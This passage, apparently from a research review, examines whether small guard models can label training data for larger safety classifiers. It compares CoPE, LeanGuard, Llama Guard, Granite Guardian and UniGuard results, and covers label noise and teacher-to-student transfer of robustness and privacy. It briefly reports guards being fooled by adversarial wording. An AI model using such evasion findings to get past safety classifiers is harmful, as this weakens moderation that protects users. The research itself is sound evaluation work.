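Ye and colleagues' result is not evidence about safety classifiers, because writing less toxic text is a different skill from recognising toxic text. They also kept only training text with a toxicity score below 0.5, and fine-tuning on such text could make a model's writing milder whether or not a smaller model was involved.

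### Where other guards got their labels

#### CoPE-B

Zentropi's CoPE-B has an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the Gemma model it started from and 0.80 for its smaller predecessor, CoPE-A. This does not count as further evidence of weak-to-strong generalisation, because nothing indicates that CoPE-A helped label CoPE-B's training data. Zentropi attributes the labels to a "4-pass LLM-assisted relabeling pipeline" and does not name the models in it.

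CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters and CoPE-A has 9 billion, but CoPE-B uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it is debatable which model is larger.

The averages also hide large differences between categories:

| Category | CoPE-A | Gemma base | CoPE-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
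| Self-harm | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Toxic speech | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Violence | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

CoPE-B does worse than the other two on sexual content. Its precision is 0.69, compared with 0.98 for CoPE-A. This drop weakly suggests that CoPE-A did not supply the labels, since some of its strength in this category should then have carried over. Zentropi advises operators to write a policy that better matches their own labelled examples.

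The toxic speech scores are more encouraging for the idea of a small teacher. Chakrabarti and colleagues define toxicity narrowly in their work on CoPE-A, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. In Zentropi's later test, the Gemma base model and GPT-5.4 were both given the toxicity policy. Both caught every violation, but only 48% of Gemma's flags and 41% of GPT-5.4's were correct. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.77 for the 9B CoPE-A. A small model that has learned an unusual policy may therefore apply it more accurately than a much larger model that has the policy in its prompt.

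All these figures come from Zentropi's own dataset. The company relabelled the test set, and if it used the same pipeline as for the training labels, CoPE-B had an advantage over every other model in the comparison. An independent check would be hard to arrange. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open tools for online safety, reports that practitioners lack reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, especially models that accept any policy.

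#### Larger models as labellers

CoPE-A itself learned from a larger model. Its labels came from SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, through a procedure that Chakrabarti and colleagues call *binocular labelling*:

1. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit labelled the same posts under each wording.
3. They reviewed only the posts where the two labels differed, then clarified the policy.
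4. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 above 0.9.

A platform could use the same procedure with a small teacher that reads policies, to direct its reviewers to the least stable labels. But the procedure only finds mistakes that depend on the wording. If the teacher misinterprets a slang term, it will probably mislabel the post under both wordings, and no reviewer will see the post.

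Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation*, call their method "weak supervision", but in a different sense. Their weak labels are human verdicts without reasoning. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reason about 7,200 Chinese texts without seeing those verdicts, then used the verdicts to filter out or correct bad reasoning. They trained an open model on the remaining reasoning.

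In one example, the teacher model, GPT-4, labelled a question about how to respond to colleagues' racist remarks as discriminatory, while the fine-tuned student model correctly labelled it harmless. However, human labels had already been used to remove many of GPT-4's mistakes from the training data.

The remaining study that comes close to testing weak-to-strong generalisation is by Ilin and colleagues. They used a 300-million-parameter classifier to choose training prompts for a 7B model, but never used the classifier's verdicts as labels.

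### Guards trained on randomly wrong labels

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* includes an experiment on label noise that seems to favour weak teachers. The paper's main model, LeanGuard, is a classifier with 395 million parameters, trained in one pass over 127,465 labelled conversations. Its score is the average F1 on three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. The experiment flipped a random share of the training labels and compared LeanGuard with T5, an older model with 220 million parameters.

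| Labels flipped | LeanGuard F1 | T5 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost only 2.5 points when 30% of its labels were flipped, while T5 lost almost twice as much. The two models differ in design as well as size, so this doesn't show that larger models handle noise better. The LeanGuard figures come from a single random seed, but they decline steadily.

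LeanGuard scored 81.43 when it trained on a quarter of the data with no labels flipped, so about 32,000 clean labels worked roughly as well as 127,000 with a fifth of them flipped. A platform choosing between cheap labels and reviewed ones could run the same comparison on its own posts.

A student can average out random label flips like those in the table, but a real teacher's mistakes come from what it cannot do. Burns and colleagues describe these mistakes as a specific form of bias, which a student can learn. The table is therefore not a reliable forecast for a real teacher that is wrong 30% of the time.

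Harmful and acceptable texts also had the same chance of having their labels flipped. Even at a 30% flip rate, most labels in any group of similar texts were still right. Real guards tend to make one kind of error more than the other. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 guards on social media content and found an average precision of 0.701 and an average recall of 0.479. A teacher with that recall labels more than half of harmful texts as acceptable. Like the self-harm teacher in the earlier example, it could produce a student that catches no harmful texts at the usual threshold, even if the teacher's misses were random.

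A more realistic version of the experiment would concentrate the same number of flips in recognisable groups, such as prompts that use role-play.

### Whether the larger guard is the better one

A student's extra size is useful only if larger models do better at the task. Poly-Guard reports an average F1 of 0.485 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 0.423 for the 8B version, and concludes that scale alone does not guarantee better moderation, but the detailed scores suggest a different explanation.

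Poly-Guard contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so a guard that flagged at random would have a precision of about 50%. Precision follows from the published figures:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1).

The 1B model's precision was between 48% and 50% in every domain, so its flags were no better than coin tosses, which would give an F1 of about 0.5 on balanced data. The 8B model had a precision of about 80% on messaging platforms, but it flagged too few texts. In the code domain, it caught only 7.5% of unsafe texts and had an F1 of 0.14. Choosing a teacher by average F1 would have meant picking the 1B model, even though its labels on these texts contain almost no information.

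The benchmark's other example is Granite Guardian, IBM's guard, where the 3B version averaged 0.774 and the 5B version 0.749. Both clearly work, but the 5B model is less strict, with lower recall in all 12 of the benchmark's test groups and higher precision in 11. On legal content, the 3B model caught 74% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged about 11% of safe ones, while the 5B model caught 51% and wrongly flagged about 1%. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms might prefer the larger model. Poly-Guard's results don't show which of the two ranks texts better, because it has no threshold-free scores, as several commercial guards do not output probabilities.

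Which size of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, performs better depends on the benchmark. On Poly-Guard, the 9B version beats the 2B version in all 12 groups, although both score poorly. In the adversarial-attack evaluation described in the first section, the 2B version did better.

#### The same data at three sizes

*UniGuard* offers a fairer comparison, because its guards were trained on the same 8,482 examples, made by rewriting 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and records of AI agents at work. The three benchmarks contain agent records or policies in forms absent from the training set.

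| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| 4B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| 8B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 | 69.2 |

If the 8B guard were trained on the 0.6B guard's labels, the gap between teacher and ceiling would be about half a point. Even closing the whole gap would hardly justify the 8B model's running costs.

There is still much room for improvement on these tasks. PolicyGuard-4B, a model built to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench. Adding training examples made from that benchmark's policies raised the 0.6B guard's score from 64.8 to 70.3, over five times the gain from moving to 8B. Training data seems to have limited these guards more than size did. A larger dataset might reveal a bigger difference between sizes, particularly since all three guards started as finished Qwen3Guard models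 and needed only a little further training.

LeanGuard's results support the same conclusion. Its average F1 of 82.9 is slightly higher than those of two larger guards trained on the same conversations, GuardReasoner-1B (82.1) and GuardReasoner-3B (82.5). At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while the reasoning guard it was compared with caught 10.1%. The GuardReasoner models write out their reasoning before each verdict, so size is not the only difference. The LeanGuard paper suggests that current benchmarks may not be hard enough for reasoning to help. They might also not be hard enough for size to help, in which case a weak-to-strong experiment would need harder test prompts to show much of a gain.

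### Robustness, fairness and privacy

A platform might want a larger model to learn properties other than accuracy from a smaller one. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether four such properties pass from teacher to student. The teacher was a Pythia language model with 14 million parameters, and the student had 410 million. None of the tasks involved moderation.

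| Property | Task | Special training | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Predict from census data who earns over $50,000 | Penalty for predictions that vary with sex | Difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions |
| Robustness to unfamiliar style | Judge the sentiment of restyled sentences, some with Shakespearean words | Random noise in the model's representation of each word | Accuracy on the restyled sentences |
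| Robustness to attack | Six language tasks | Practice on inputs altered to cause mistakes | Accuracy on altered inputs |
| Privacy | Continue emails from the company Enron | A cap on each example's influence, plus random noise | Share of the real text that the model reproduces |

Researchers compared three arrangements: no special training, special training for the teacher only, and special training for both models. The next table shows where the student did better than its teacher on the property being studied.

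| Special training | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" in the middle row does not rule out some transfer. Special training raised the teacher's accuracy under attack from 71% to 78%. Its student also became more robust, though not more robust than the improved teacher. Students of fairer teachers became fairer too. Only the teacher's labels had changed, so the students must have learned these improvements from the labels.

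The bottom row is harder to interpret, because the student's own special training could account for its lead. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not train such a student on labels from an ordinary teacher, which would have shown how much the teacher's special training added. For robustness to attack, the students no longer outperformed the teacher when it had 70 million parameters, even when both models had special training. Gains in fairness and robustness to attack came with a drop of no more than 1.5% in accuracy on the main task.

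Robustness to attack is probably the most valuable of these properties in moderation, because guards differ so much in it. Poly-Guard took unsafe texts that five leading guards all flagged and added wording designed to fool the guards. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 93% of the texts, while WildGuard, a guard from the research institute Ai2, missed 20%. A platform could try to give a larger model WildGuard's robustness by training it on WildGuard's labels, but nobody has reported doing this. The Pythia results suggest that some robustness would carry over, and that the larger model's training data should also include attacked texts.

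Privacy did not carry over from teacher to student in any arrangement. The teacher reproduced 18% of the real email text after ordinary training and 14% after private training. The student reproduced 45% when it learned from the ordinary teacher and 44% when it learned from the private one. When the student was itself trained privately, it reproduced 26%, still well above the teacher's rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that the teacher's protection covers only the teacher's training data. The student trains on a separate set of emails, and larger models memorise more of their training data.

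A platform that fine-tunes a larger classifier on users' private messages would therefore have to protect those messages during that training, no matter how carefully it had trained the small model. A classifier that returns only a score cannot reproduce a message, but an attacker may still be able to work out whether a particular message was in its training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the larger student was also more exposed to this kind of attack.
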